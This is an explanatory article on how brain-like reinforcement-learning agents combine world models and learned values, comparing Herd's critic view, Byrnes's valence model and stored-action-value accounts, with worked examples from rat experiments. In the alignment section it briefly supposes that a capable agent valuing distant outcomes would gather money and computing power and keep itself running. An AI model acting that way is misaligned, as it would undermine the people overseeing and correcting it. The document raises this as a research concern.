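# Do brain-like agents value predicted outcomes or actions?

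## Rewards, values and world models

In AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend, a brain-like agent is an artificial agent that learns and decides in roughly the way mammals do. It learns a model of the world, which lets it predict the outcomes of its actions, and it separately learns how good or bad things are. To decide, it has to combine the two, and researchers disagree about how. The agent might score the outcome it predicts, the whole plan with action and outcome mixed together, or only the action, based on how much reward that action has brought in the past.

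Most of the terms used in this subject come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error. The field borrowed heavily from the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists later used its equations to describe the brain, so the same few terms are now used for rats, people and machines.

### The parts of a learning agent

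*Reward* is the signal that measures how good or bad the present moment is. In a machine, it is a number computed by code that a programmer writes (the reward function), such as one point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. In an animal, reward comes largely from innate circuits that respond to food, warmth, pain and the like. Probably no single nerve signal matches the number in the equations, which stands for the combined effect of many signals. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, survival and reproduction could not themselves serve as the rewards, because an animal that had to learn from them would die or fail to mate before it learned anything useful. Animals instead learn from more immediate rewards, such as food and warmth. Play and exploration are also rewarding, though their benefits come only later.

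Reward concerns the present, while a good decision usually depends on what comes afterwards. Agents therefore learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. A state is the agent's situation, so far as the agent can tell what it is. In symbols:

V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards on successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a light regularly comes on before a meal, the state "light on" has a high value even though the light itself gives no reward. Researchers call the part of an agent that estimates value the *critic*.

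An *action value*, Q(s, a), is an estimate of how much reward follows from taking action a in state s. The agent stores it as a single number, without recording which outcome the action leads to. The *policy*, or *actor*, is the part of the agent that proposes or selects actions. It can be as simple as a rule to take the action with the highest value, or it can involve a long search.

The *world model* predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. An *outcome* is a state or event that the agent predicts an action will cause, such as food arriving or pain stopping. An animal can learn a world model without any reward. In a 1920s experiment, one group of rats explored a maze with no food in it and seemed to learn little. Once the experimenters put food in the goal box, those rats quickly caught up with others that had found food there from the start. They had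 apparently already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward function as a numerical encoding of a desired outcome, used to evaluate the consequences of actions. It treats the learned world model as an optional aid to planning. This is a fair account of how a designer grades an agent, but it doesn't settle what the agent uses to choose actions. An agent rewarded only for outcomes can still end up storing just the values of actions.

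### Learning from prediction errors

A critic improves by comparing what it expected with what happened. The value of a state ought to equal the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. The *reward prediction error*, δ (delta), measures how far the current estimates miss that mark:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, s is the state the agent just left, s′ is the state it entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The critic then moves its old estimate a fraction of the distance towards the new one, changing V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

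Suppose an experimenter sounds a tone, turns on a light, and then gives a hungry rat sugar water worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. The rat is partway through learning and has a value of 4 for the tone and 8 for the light. When the light follows the tone, no reward has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and the value of the tone rises to 4 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 4.32. The sugar water then arrives and the trial ends, so δ = 10 + 0 − 8 = 2, and the value of the light rises to 8.2. The tone has gained value although no reward came directly after it, because value passes backwards from the sugar water to the light and from the light to the tone.

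After many trials, the light's value settles at 10 and the tone's at 9, and the errors between the tone and the sugar water fall to zero. If the experimenter then shows the light but withholds the sugar water, the error is δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the light's value drops back to 9.

Many neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behave much like δ. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, reviews the parallel in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. When a light comes on three seconds before each food pellet, a hungry mouse releases more and more dopamine at the light as it learns, and less and less at the pellet. If the pellet follows only half the time, the light produces about half as much dopamine. But when a reward arrives early, the simple equation implies a dip in firing when the reward would normally have come,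 and recordings do not show one. Herd also cautions that most of the good evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions like these, so applying it to human deliberation about careers or politics is an extrapolation.

In an agent with both an actor and a critic, the same error trains both. It adjusts the critic's estimates to make them more accurate, and it makes the actor more likely to repeat an action after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. In the simplest designs, the critic scores states without information about actions, and the actor receives the error but not the reward.

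### Two levers

The hungry rat now chooses between two levers in a box. The left one delivers sugar water, worth 10, and the right one delivers food pellets, worth 6. Each delivery is immediate and ends the trial, so discounting has no effect.

The first agent learns action values. Each press moves the stored value of that action a tenth of the way towards the reward received. The value of pressing left rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71, and reaches about 9.95 after fifty presses. The value of pressing right approaches 6 in the same way. After learning, the agent presses left.

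Next, the experimenter moves the rat to a different cage without levers and makes the sugar water worthless to it, either by letting the rat drink until it wants no more or by making it ill after it drinks. The value of sugar water drops from 10 to 0. The experimenter then returns the rat to the box.

The agent with stored action values still presses left. It pressed no lever in the other cage, so it had no prediction error for pressing, and its values are still 10 for left and 6 for right. It has no record that the 10 came from sugar water, so it can correct that value only by pressing left and collecting the worthless drink. Five presses lower the value to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and finally 5.90, which is below 6, so the agent switches to the right lever.

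A second agent has learned that the left lever leads to sugar water and the right lever to pellets, and it keeps a separate score for each food. When it chooses, it predicts the outcomes of each action and adds up their scores, weighted by how likely they are:

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × value(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a. At first, pressing left scores 1 × 10 and pressing right scores 1 × 6. Drinking in the other cage then lowers the value of sugar water from 10 to 0, so pressing left scores 0. This agent presses right at its first opportunity, even though pressing a lever has never given it a bad drink.

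| Agent | Left / right before | Left / right after | First press after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores action values | 10 / 6 | 10 / 6 | Left |
| Predicts outcomes and scores them | 10 / 6 | 0 / 6 | Right |

Researchers call the first agent's way of choosing *model-free* and the second's *model-based*. Psychologists draw a closely related distinction between habits and goal-directed action. The two agents behave identically until the sugar water loses its worth, so experimenters change the worth of an outcome and look at the first presses afterwards. They have run this test on real animals since the early 1980s, with results that vary with the amount of training.

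Looking up an action's stored value is fast and doesn't use a world model, so errors in the model can't affect it. Planning takes more computation and is affected by errors in the world model, but it adjusts immediately when an outcome's value changes or an action starts to lead to a different outcome. An agent can use both methods, and many neuroscientists think brains do.

Model-based choice also comes in degrees, depending on how far ahead the agent predicts before it scores the predicted state. Suppose a lamp lights up after every left press, just before the sugar water arrives. During training, the lamp acquires a high value of its own. An agent that looks only one step ahead predicts the lamp, uses the critic's stored score for it, and keeps pressing left, because nothing in the other cage changed that score. An agent that looks two steps ahead predicts the sugar water and switches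 to the right lever.

### Wanting and liking

None of these quantities measures pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. These rats will starve beside available food unless someone feeds them. Yet they still made the facial movements that signal enjoyment when given sugar, and they could still learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson call what the rats had lost "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, and what they had kept "liking", the pleasure of getting it. People can also show "wanting" without "liking". Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose so low that they thought it was a placebo. A critic's values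 are closer to "wanting" because they guide choice. The rats' new dislikes also complicate any account in which all learning depends on dopamine, because the rats learned them with almost no dopamine left.

### Why alignment researchers ask

The term "brain-like" is common in alignment largely because of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His series on the subject, which he describes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, is about how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that worked on the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet reproduced in software. In his account, the cortex learns from scratch during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures beneath it, supply a largely innate reward function. He traces all human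 desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to that function. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. If its reward function always returned zero, he says, it would make random moves forever and never start to fight for justice.

Parts of this account are contested, and Byrnes himself expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But the idea of a brain-like agent doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only an agent that combines a learned world model, a learned value function and a fixed reward function. Developers already use model-based reinforcement learning in game-playing and robotics, as the essay in Asterisk notes, but they train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differently. How much the study of brain-like agents will matter for AI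 safety therefore depends partly on what kind of AI people build.

The programmers of such an agent could write any reward function they liked, but the agent would learn its values, and those values would decide what it planned for. Suppose, for example, that the rats' sugar water is good again, and the experimenter replaces the left lever with a chain that releases the same drink. A rat that values sugar water will pull the chain if its world model includes it, but a rat with only a stored value for pressing left has no reason to touch it.

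The same difference could be dangerous in a capable machine. An agent that values some distant state of the world has reason to gather money and computing power and to keep itself running, because these help with almost any goal. Alignment researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. Byrnes thinks it comes from preferences about the future, especially the state of the world weeks or months ahead, and not from every kind of motivation. He also thinks that an AGI with no such preferences would accomplish little. If he is right on both points, how much an agent chooses by predicted outcomes affects both what it can do and how far people can trust it.

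Researchers have three main views on what the agent scores. Herd holds that when people think ahead before acting, a learned critic scores the outcome they predict. Byrnes holds that the brain scores the whole current thought, which may combine an action with its expected result. The third view is that the agent acts from stored action values, habits or a policy shaped by earlier rewards, without scoring any outcome when it chooses.

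A rat that keeps pressing left fits the view that no outcome is scored. One that switches at once is harder to interpret, because it may have scored sugar water by itself, as in Herd's account, or the combined thought of pressing left and drinking sugar water, which the drink made unappealing. The two accounts are easier to distinguish when the action itself is appealing or unappealing, as when someone wants the result of a lie but recoils from telling it.

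## The view that a learned critic scores predicted outcomes

Suppose someone is deciding how to get to work. If a critic scores predicted outcomes, as Herd believes, the policy first proposes an action, such as cycling. The world model then predicts possible outcomes, such as a pleasant ride or a soaking, and the critic estimates how good each would be. If the combined estimate is high enough, the person cycles. Otherwise the policy proposes something else, such as the bus, and the process repeats.

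The combined estimate uses the same formula as the rat that switched levers, with the current situation, s, added and the critic supplying the value of each outcome, V(o):

score(a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × V(o)

If cycling has a 0.8 chance of a pleasant ride, worth 6, and a 0.2 chance of a soaking, worth −4, it scores 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. If the bus has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time, worth 3, and a 0.1 chance of arriving late, worth −5, it scores 2.2. The action has no score of its own, so a person who hates pedalling uphill will give cycling a lower score only if the world model predicts the discomfort as one of the results.

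The main attraction of this arrangement is that the critic can score the outcome of an action the agent has never tried. When a new tram line opens, the commuter can score it as soon as the world model predicts when the tram will arrive, because the critic already has a value for arriving on time. An agent that stored only action values would have to ride the tram to learn its value. The critic also lets the planner stop before it has predicted every step to the final outcome. Herd's example is chess, where people look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is.

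### Planning against stored values

In the most influential model of this kind of planning in the brain, planning controls behavior only part of the time. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that two systems compete to choose actions. One plans with a world model and depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The other looks up stored action values and depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region associated with habits.

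Their planner works out the value of an action by searching through a tree of possible futures:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The search stops at the end of a trial, where the value is the worth of the outcome the animal has reached. For example, a rat may have to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray to get a pellet. To evaluate the press, the planner predicts the steps that lead from it to the pellet, then uses the pellet's worth to value the press. If the pellet becomes worthless, the next search gives the press a value of 0.

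When the two systems' estimates differ, the model uses the more certain one, even if it is lower. Each system keeps a spread of possible values for every action, and a narrower spread means more certainty. Suppose the rat no longer wants the pellet, and the planner estimates the value of pressing at 0.1 with a variance of 0.02, while the stored value is still 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. The model uses 0.9 because its variance is smaller, so the rat keeps pressing.

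Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it uses each experience more fully. One new fact about the tray immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads there, whereas stored values pass new information back only one step at a time. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of a search adds some error, since a brain can't explore every branch, and that looking up a stored value adds none. They also assume that both systems give less weight to old experience because the world may change, so neither ever becomes completely certain. After long training, the search errors make the planner's estimate less certain than the stored value for the lever press, which is two steps from the food. The planner's estimate remains more certain for entering the tray, which is only one step away. It also remains more certain when the rat has two actions that earn two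 different foods, because the rat then has less recent experience of each.

These results match what experimenters saw in rats. After moderate training, rats pressed less once the food lost its value, but after long training on a single lever they kept pressing. Rats with long training on two actions for two foods remained sensitive to the loss of value. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum kept even heavily trained rats sensitive, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made moderately trained rats insensitive. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on tray entries is weaker. The match is also less impressive than a successful prediction would have been, because they built the model to explain known results and aimed to reproduce the pattern rather than the exact numbers.

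The model supports the idea that brains score predicted outcomes, but it leaves open whether a critic trained by dopamine provides the scores. Its planner learns the pellet's value directly from experiencing the pellet, and Daw and colleagues regarded the role of dopamine in planning as unresolved. They did suggest that a planner could search part of the tree and use a stored value in place of the rest, as a chess player does. Such a planner could then make the same mistake as the agent that looked ahead only as far as the lamp.

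### Preferences as critic values

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd gives the critic a much larger role. He proposes that human preferences, including those for abstractions, may largely be a critic's estimates of future reward. In the strongest version of his proposal, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine. The same would apply to small, temporary aims, such as a programmer's wish to finish one function before starting the next. Herd thinks these aims and what people call their values may lie on a continuum.

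The idea draws heavily on the neuroscientist Read Montague, who argued in a popular 2006 book that people can treat almost anything as a source of reward. Montague called this a human superpower. Herd takes him to mean that people have a more powerful critic than other mammals and that this is the source of human intelligence. A critic can learn to value a light that predicts sugar water, and then a tone that predicts the light. If it receives abstract concepts as inputs, it could in principle learn to value those in the same way.

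Herd offers some evidence that the human critic responds to more than food and drink. Brain scans show activity consistent with dopamine release when people receive money or social approval. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a coming drink of water, even when the information can't change how much water the monkeys get. Herd accepts that no such result directly demonstrates his proposal. The results all concern concrete or near-term rewards, which are very different from a lifelong commitment to freedom.

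Herd cautions that V(o) depends on the agent's history as well as the outcome, because dopamine responses adjust to recent experience. Four pellets produce a large response if they are the most an animal has had in an experiment, but only about four tenths as much if it has recently had ten. Herd concludes that people are not maximising any single quantity. A critic that responds to concepts would also let people reward themselves by daydreaming, unless it learned to tell plans from fantasies, which Herd thinks it can.

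### One plan at a time

In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021) earlier simulated how such decisions might work. They trained a small neural network on an abstract task. On each trial, the network received one of ten situations and one of four goals, and had to choose among five plans. Each plan led to a fixed result in that situation, and each result led to one of four outcomes. The network earned a reward if the outcome matched its goal.

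The network has four main parts. A *proposer* suggests a plan. A *predictor* predicts the result, then the outcome, and then how valuable that outcome is for the current goal. An *actor*, modelled on the basal ganglia (a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum), accepts or rejects the plan. If the actor rejects it, the proposer suggests another, up to a limit of five. After the actor accepts a plan and the outcome arrives, a *critic* compares the reward with the reward it had predicted, and the error trains the proposer and the actor.

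Herd and colleagues left four of the forty combinations of situation and goal out of training to test the network on new ones. They also tested versions of the network with parts missing. Chance performance was about 32%.

| Version | Good plans, familiar combinations | Good plans, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| No proposer: considers plans in random order | 95.8% | 92.0% |
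| Predicts value without predicting an outcome | 92.9% | 25.9% |
| No proposer or predictor | 69.9% | 21.1% |

The simulation's strongest argument for scoring outcomes comes from how two versions of the agent handled new combinations. The version that predicted only how valuable a plan would be, which is close to an agent with stored action values, did well on familiar combinations but no better than chance on new ones. The version without a proposer had learned separately where each plan leads and which outcome satisfies which goal, so it could put the two together in new combinations.

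The full network did worse on new combinations because it had formed a habit. By the end of training, its first suggestion was right 74% of the time, and the actor had learned to accept first suggestions without much checking. On new combinations, the first suggestion was right only 22% of the time, but the actor still tended to accept it. Herd and colleagues think that human habits may form in this way. In their account, the same circuit does less checking, whereas in Daw and colleagues' account a separate system takes over. A companion paper by O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum…*, also treats habit and deliberation as ends of a continuum.

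Herd and colleagues argue that people consider options one at a time when a decision is new and complex, and in parallel when it is simple and well practised. The activity of their network resembles recordings from monkeys choosing between two options, though they acknowledge that they designed the network to consider one option at a time.

The simulation fits Herd's later proposal imperfectly. The estimate that determines whether the agent goes ahead comes from the predictor, which the experimenters place in the cortex, while the part they call the critic works only after the outcome. The mismatch is partly one of naming, since the predictor also estimates reward, which is a critic's job. But it also means that a brain could hold its estimates of value in more than one place. The experimenters also supplied the goal on every trial and made an outcome worth 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't.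 The network therefore shows how an agent can use the value of an outcome, but not how a person might come to value freedom.

### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who draws on both neuroscience and machine learning, has an account of where such values come from, which he calls speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. He thinks the basal ganglia learn values in the ordinary model-free way, but for the *latent states* of the cortex's world model. These are the internal codes that the cortex develops as it learns to predict experience, including a great deal of language. In his account, children constantly hear adults talk about fairness and honesty, so their world models come to represent these concepts clearly. Praise and blame then attach value to these concepts.

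Because the critic reads these codes, it also gives similar values to concepts with similar codes. In a simple version, a concept is a list of numbers, z, and the critic multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

V(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Suppose the weights are 8 and 0. A concept with the code (1, 0) has a value of 8, and an unrelated one with the code (0.1, 1) has a value of 0.8. If someone keeps hearing the two mentioned together, the code of the unrelated concept might shift to (0.6, 1), which raises its value to 4.8 even though it has never led to reward. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically separate political questions so often go together.

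Millidge keeps the learned critic but ties it less closely to outcomes, since a latent state can represent an action, a social role or the idea of what one ought to do, as well as a future event. He thinks that people whose basic needs are met often plan by querying their world model for what they should do in a situation, instead of searching for the most rewarding result.

Byrnes agreed with much of this in his reply. He describes the whole brain as model-based because the cortex serves as the model, whereas Millidge reserves the term for choosing actions by explicitly simulating their consequences. Both think the brain has no built-in procedure for simulating the future step by step, though people can learn to do it. Byrnes was less convinced that language matters so much, because people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some have trouble putting their values into words.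 Millidge answered that by "linguistic" he mainly meant abstract.

They also differed on how much culture explains. Byrnes thinks the desire to impress one's friends is as much an innate source of reward as the desire to eat when hungry. Millidge accepts that status is rewarding, but doubts that it directly explains most of what people do. Byrnes gave his own integrity as an example of how an innate drive can produce a lasting value. Social drives and circumstances led him to think well of acting with integrity, and he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure nobody would catch him if he didn't.

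### The heroin objection

A commenter on Herd's post objected that preferences can't simply be the critic's values, because heroin would excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't want it. According to the commenter, the critic trains the actor over a lifetime, and the actor learns to stay away from drugs, so the preference against heroin is stored in the actor. If a scientist could separate the reward circuitry of someone who doesn't want heroin from the rest of their brain, it would still rate heroin highly.

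Herd replied that the critic scores everything the person predicts, including withdrawal and years of stealing to pay for the next dose. Suppose the pleasure is certain and worth 10, while ruin has a 0.3 chance and is worth −100. Taking heroin then scores 10 − 30 = −20. If the person doesn't think of the ruin, taking heroin scores 10, and Herd accepts that they would decide based on the expected pleasure.

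His reply is convincing within its limits, partly because the objection confuses reward with the critic's estimate of it. The rush from heroin is a reward, and it can train the critic only after someone has taken the drug. Before that, the critic's estimate must come from whatever else the person has learned about heroin, which is mostly bad. We can therefore infer little about how people's critics rate heroin now from the fact that it would excite them if they tried it.

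But Herd's reply also gives the actor an important role in what people want. He thinks the actor probably governs whether a person predicts the consequences at all. Two people could have the same critic and the same knowledge of drugs and still choose differently because one habitually thinks about next year. Most people would call that a difference in what they want, and it would be stored in the actor. Herd also accepts that people acting out of habit may not consult the critic until they have finished, if at all. He maintains that the critic is still in control because it trained the actor, except when the actor makes errors in generalising to new situations. The commenter argued that those generalisations can be part of a person's values.

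Another reason to keep preferences and critic values apart is that, in the actor-critic model in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), the critic learns how much reward follows when people behave as they actually do, not as they ideally would. For a gambler who always loses his wages, being near a casino on payday may come to have a low value, even though he could walk past and keep the money. Because this estimate depends on his own weaknesses, it is a poor guide to what he would choose on reflection.

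John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tries to separate values from reward differently. In a discussion with Byrnes, he proposed that the brain learns a model of its own reward function and keeps correcting it to match the rewards it receives. In his proposal, a person's values are one hidden variable in that model, alongside others that affect reward. The model can therefore represent heroin as rewarding but not valuable, just as someone can know that a thermometer held over a flame will show the wrong room temperature. Because the agent plans with its values and not with the whole model of reward, it need not pursue the drug.

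Byrnes asked how the brain would pick out one variable in its world model as the person's values and connect it to decisions, and what would happen if the world model contained no such variable. He puts the value function outside the world model, in the striatum. The world model may also describe the value function, as it describes the person's arm, but that description doesn't make the decisions. Wentworth accepted, as a difficulty for his view, that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so whatever directly controls their choices can't be their best estimate of those values. He also suspected that the part of the brain that models values has some innate structure, but didn't know what it was.

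Herd's claim is therefore more plausible as an account of deliberation than of everything people want. When people predict an outcome before they act, a learned estimate of its worth probably helps decide what they do. That would explain how they can change course without first trying the alternative, and Herd's simulation shows why it would be useful in new situations. But the estimate may cover more than outcomes. Byrnes's wish to act with integrity when nobody will find out is hard to express as a value for what happens next. Herd could count "having acted dishonestly" as one of the outcomes, but then the outcome would include the action, and his view would differ little from the idea that the brain scores the whole plan.

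## The view that whole thoughts are scored, outcomes and actions together

Byrnes thinks the brain scores whatever a person is thinking at the moment. If the thought is a plan to lie in an interview and get the job, both the lie and the job affect the score. On this view, the brain also scores thoughts that contain no predicted outcome, such as a memory, a sight or an impulse to stand up. Byrnes calls the score *valence*. A thought with positive valence feels appealing and tends to stay in mind, while one with negative valence feels unpleasant and tends to be replaced by another.

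He develops the idea in a series of posts. He announced a revised edition in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* and rewrote parts of the series again in June 2026. He presents its neuroscience as his current view, not as a consensus in the field.

### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes's model of the brain has three parts. The *Thought Generator*, roughly the cortex, produces thoughts. It contains the world model and also serves as the actor, proposing what to do. The *Thought Assessors* are a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, in regions such as the striatum and the amygdala. The *Steering Subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits and ultimately determines valence.

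A decision begins when the Thought Generator settles on a thought. What the person sees and knows limits which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar, but can't think that they are doing it now. Many thoughts remain possible, and over a lifetime the Thought Generator learns to produce ones with high valence.

Each Thought Assessor predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the response to a sweet taste, goosebumps, tears or valence. The assessors take the thought as their input, so the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now" is enough for one to predict sweetness before any candy reaches the tongue. Byrnes can also bring tears to his eyes just by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

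The innate circuits need these predictions because they cannot interpret the thought directly. Genes can't build a circuit that responds to tax law, as they can for sugar, because each brain represents tax law in its own way, if at all. The assessors convert any thought into the same fixed list of predictions, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. The innate circuits combine the scorecard with information about pain, hunger and so on, and set the valence. A thought with high valence persists and can start to control movement. If the valence is very negative, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another.

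People therefore compare many options one after another. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and the second thought stays only if its valence is higher. Byrnes thinks the brain can't hold both plans at once because they are different patterns of activity in the same neurons, and he cites a simulation by Herd and colleagues as support. He thinks even fish choose this way. In his invented example, a fish swimming left towards its cave sees a path to a reef on the right. For perhaps a quarter of a second its thought is "I am swimming right to the reef". If that thought has lower valence, the old one returns and the fish swims on, with at most a slight twitch to the right. He accepts that the brain also compares some possibilities in parallel while a thought is still forming.

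### Deferring and overriding

The assessor that predicts valence is the critic in this model. Its output is only a guess, and the Steering Subsystem can treat the guess in two ways. In *defer-to-predictor mode*, it adopts the guess as the actual valence. In *override mode*, it ignores the guess and sets the valence from its own calculation. Byrnes doubts that the brain switches cleanly between the two, and suggests that it may take a weighted average:

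valence = (1 − w) × guess + w × innate estimate

Deferring corresponds to w = 0 and overriding to w = 1. Each predicted signal can have its own setting, so the brain can defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps.

An override can happen because the innate circuits receive separate evidence, such as pain, a taste or the sight of a snake. It can also happen because the body's current state makes another assessor's prediction more important, as when a salt-deprived rat expects a salty taste that it has always disliked.

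The assessor learns from the difference between the actual valence and its guess. While the thought and the situation stay the same, that difference is:

valence − guess = w × (innate estimate − guess)

Suppose the guess is 2 and the innate circuits respond to a new taste with an estimate of 9. In override mode the error is 7, so the next guess will be higher. If the guess and the estimate each get a weight of one half, the valence is 5.5 and the error is 3.5. In defer-to-predictor mode the error is 0, so the guess stays at 2 however long the thought lasts. Overrides are therefore the original source of information about what is good, and deferring lets the brain act on what it learned from earlier overrides. When one thought follows another, the guess for the first also moves towards the valence of the second, as the rat's value for the tone moved towards its value for the light.

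Byrnes describes valence as an odd mixture of reward and the value function. It is closest to reward when the Steering Subsystem overrides the learned prediction, and closest to a learned value when the Steering Subsystem defers to that prediction. Valence also depends on what the animal is thinking, whereas reward in most textbook models depends only on the state and the action.

### The first bite of cake

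Byrnes illustrates the model with his first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before he tried it, he would have said it would be very good, and believed it. But his Thought Assessors, which learn from the Steering Subsystem and not from his opinions, predicted only a mild response.

When he took a bite, some taste signals went to the cortex, where they became part of the current thought. Others went to the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits made him salivate, released hormones and changed his heart rate. The response was much stronger than the assessors had predicted, so the Steering Subsystem sent them a correction. The assessors then adjusted their response to the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta", which was active at the time. Afterwards, any thought containing that concept led them to predict more sweetness, more salivation and higher valence.

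The thought "I'll phone the bakery, and next week I'll eat prinsesstårta" now also appeals to Byrnes because it contains the concept of prinsesstårta, even though the bite taught him nothing about bakeries. In the model, this is how people can plan for an outcome without having practiced the actions that produce it.

Byrnes describes planning as a series of thoughts that come closer and closer to the real event: an idle memory of the cake, a possible way to get some, a decision to order it, and finally a forkful on its way to his mouth. Valence rises with each step, so each thought tends to replace the one before it. If his mind drifts back from a decision to an idle memory, valence falls. He thinks the assessors learn early in life which kinds of thought usually come just before the real thing, and that this also helps people tell plans from fantasies. He says he has no rigorous model of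 this process, and he takes no position on what in the cortex makes one thought seem more real than another.

Most of the bodily predictions are active only in the last seconds before eating. Byrnes now thinks that longer plans depend mostly on valence, a point he overlooked in his first version and added in 2024. He thinks the other assessors still play a smaller role in people. Suppose he feels sick when he phones the bakery. One assessor weakly predicts that the call will lead to eating, and the innate circuits, which also receive nausea signals, lower the valence of making the call. He knows he will want the cake next week, but ordering it still feels slightly disgusting.

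He may place the order anyway because the learned valence of the cake is high enough to outweigh the nausea. Or he may think of himself as someone with foresight who doesn't act on passing moods, and that thought may have enough valence to make him call. The call and the cake are the same in both cases, but a different part of the thought makes him act.

### How concepts gain and lose valence

The process that attached valence to the cake is *credit assignment*. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." A person who unexpectedly wins a prize may, without choosing to, come to feel better about hard work or about their lucky underwear, depending on what they were thinking about when they heard the news.

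By the same rule, a means can gain value of its own. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and taking it out had no appeal by itself. Suppose that checking Twitter was worth 5 to him and taking out the phone 0, so that the thought "I'll take out my phone and check Twitter" had a valence of 5. He was also thinking about the phone each time the reward came, so some of the credit went to taking it out. If that raised the value of taking it out to 2, the thought of doing so would appeal to him even when he wasn't thinking of Twitter. He did start taking out his phone without knowing why.

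Byrnes once used this example to argue that the brain has no basic distinction between things people want as a means and things they want for their own sake. In January 2026 he deleted the whole passage because he had decided that everything in it was wrong, confused or already said elsewhere. He has kept the rule about credit, though, and the example still follows from it.

The later reaching resembles the rat's continued pressing of the left lever, because in both cases the agent values an action without thinking of an outcome. Byrnes can explain this without a separate habit system, since a thought can consist of an action and little else, and the assessors can learn a value for that thought as they can for any other.

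The simple rule needs several amendments. If someone punches a man in the back while he is thinking about last night's television, the pain should not make him dread the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain usually turns attention to the pain before it assigns blame, so the television is no longer the active thought. Food can also cause sickness that starts hours after the meal. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons representing a taste stay in a special chemical state for several hours, during which the brain can still link the taste to the sickness. The brother of one of his readers used to like mushrooms, but has hated them since he ate some at a restaurant and got carsick later that day.

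Some assessors also seem unable to learn from certain kinds of thought. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't readily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds. Learning also depends on which concept is learned first. Once one concept predicts a reward accurately, there is no prediction error left, so the assessor doesn't learn from a second concept that would have predicted the reward equally well.

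People can therefore know something without being motivated by it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is sure it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. He infers that credit assignment responds strongly to experience and only weakly to hearsay, which would explain why people become addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about it. In Herd's reply to the heroin objection, the critic scores ruin as a predicted outcome of taking the drug. But in Byrnes's model, predicting ruin deters a person only if the assessors have already learned to respond badly to the idea of it, however likely the person knows it to be.

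People also can't want something they have no concept of. Someone might be delighted by an unfamiliar kind of cat, but until they see or imagine one, their thoughts can't include it, so they won't make plans to find one.

### One future, several descriptions

Valence can attach to concepts that have nothing to do with decisions. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes gives the example of liking the moon. He says the moon seems cool in itself only because his brain has learned to raise the valence of any thought in which the concept "the moon" is active.

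If the assessors respond to concepts, then a plan's appeal depends on which concepts the person uses to think about it. A thought can include only some features of a future event, and the person fits those into familiar categories. Byrnes gives the example of someone who might read a very long series of essays on rationality as a hazing ritual to join a group, or in order to think clearly. The thoughts differ even though the reading is the same, so their valence may differ too.

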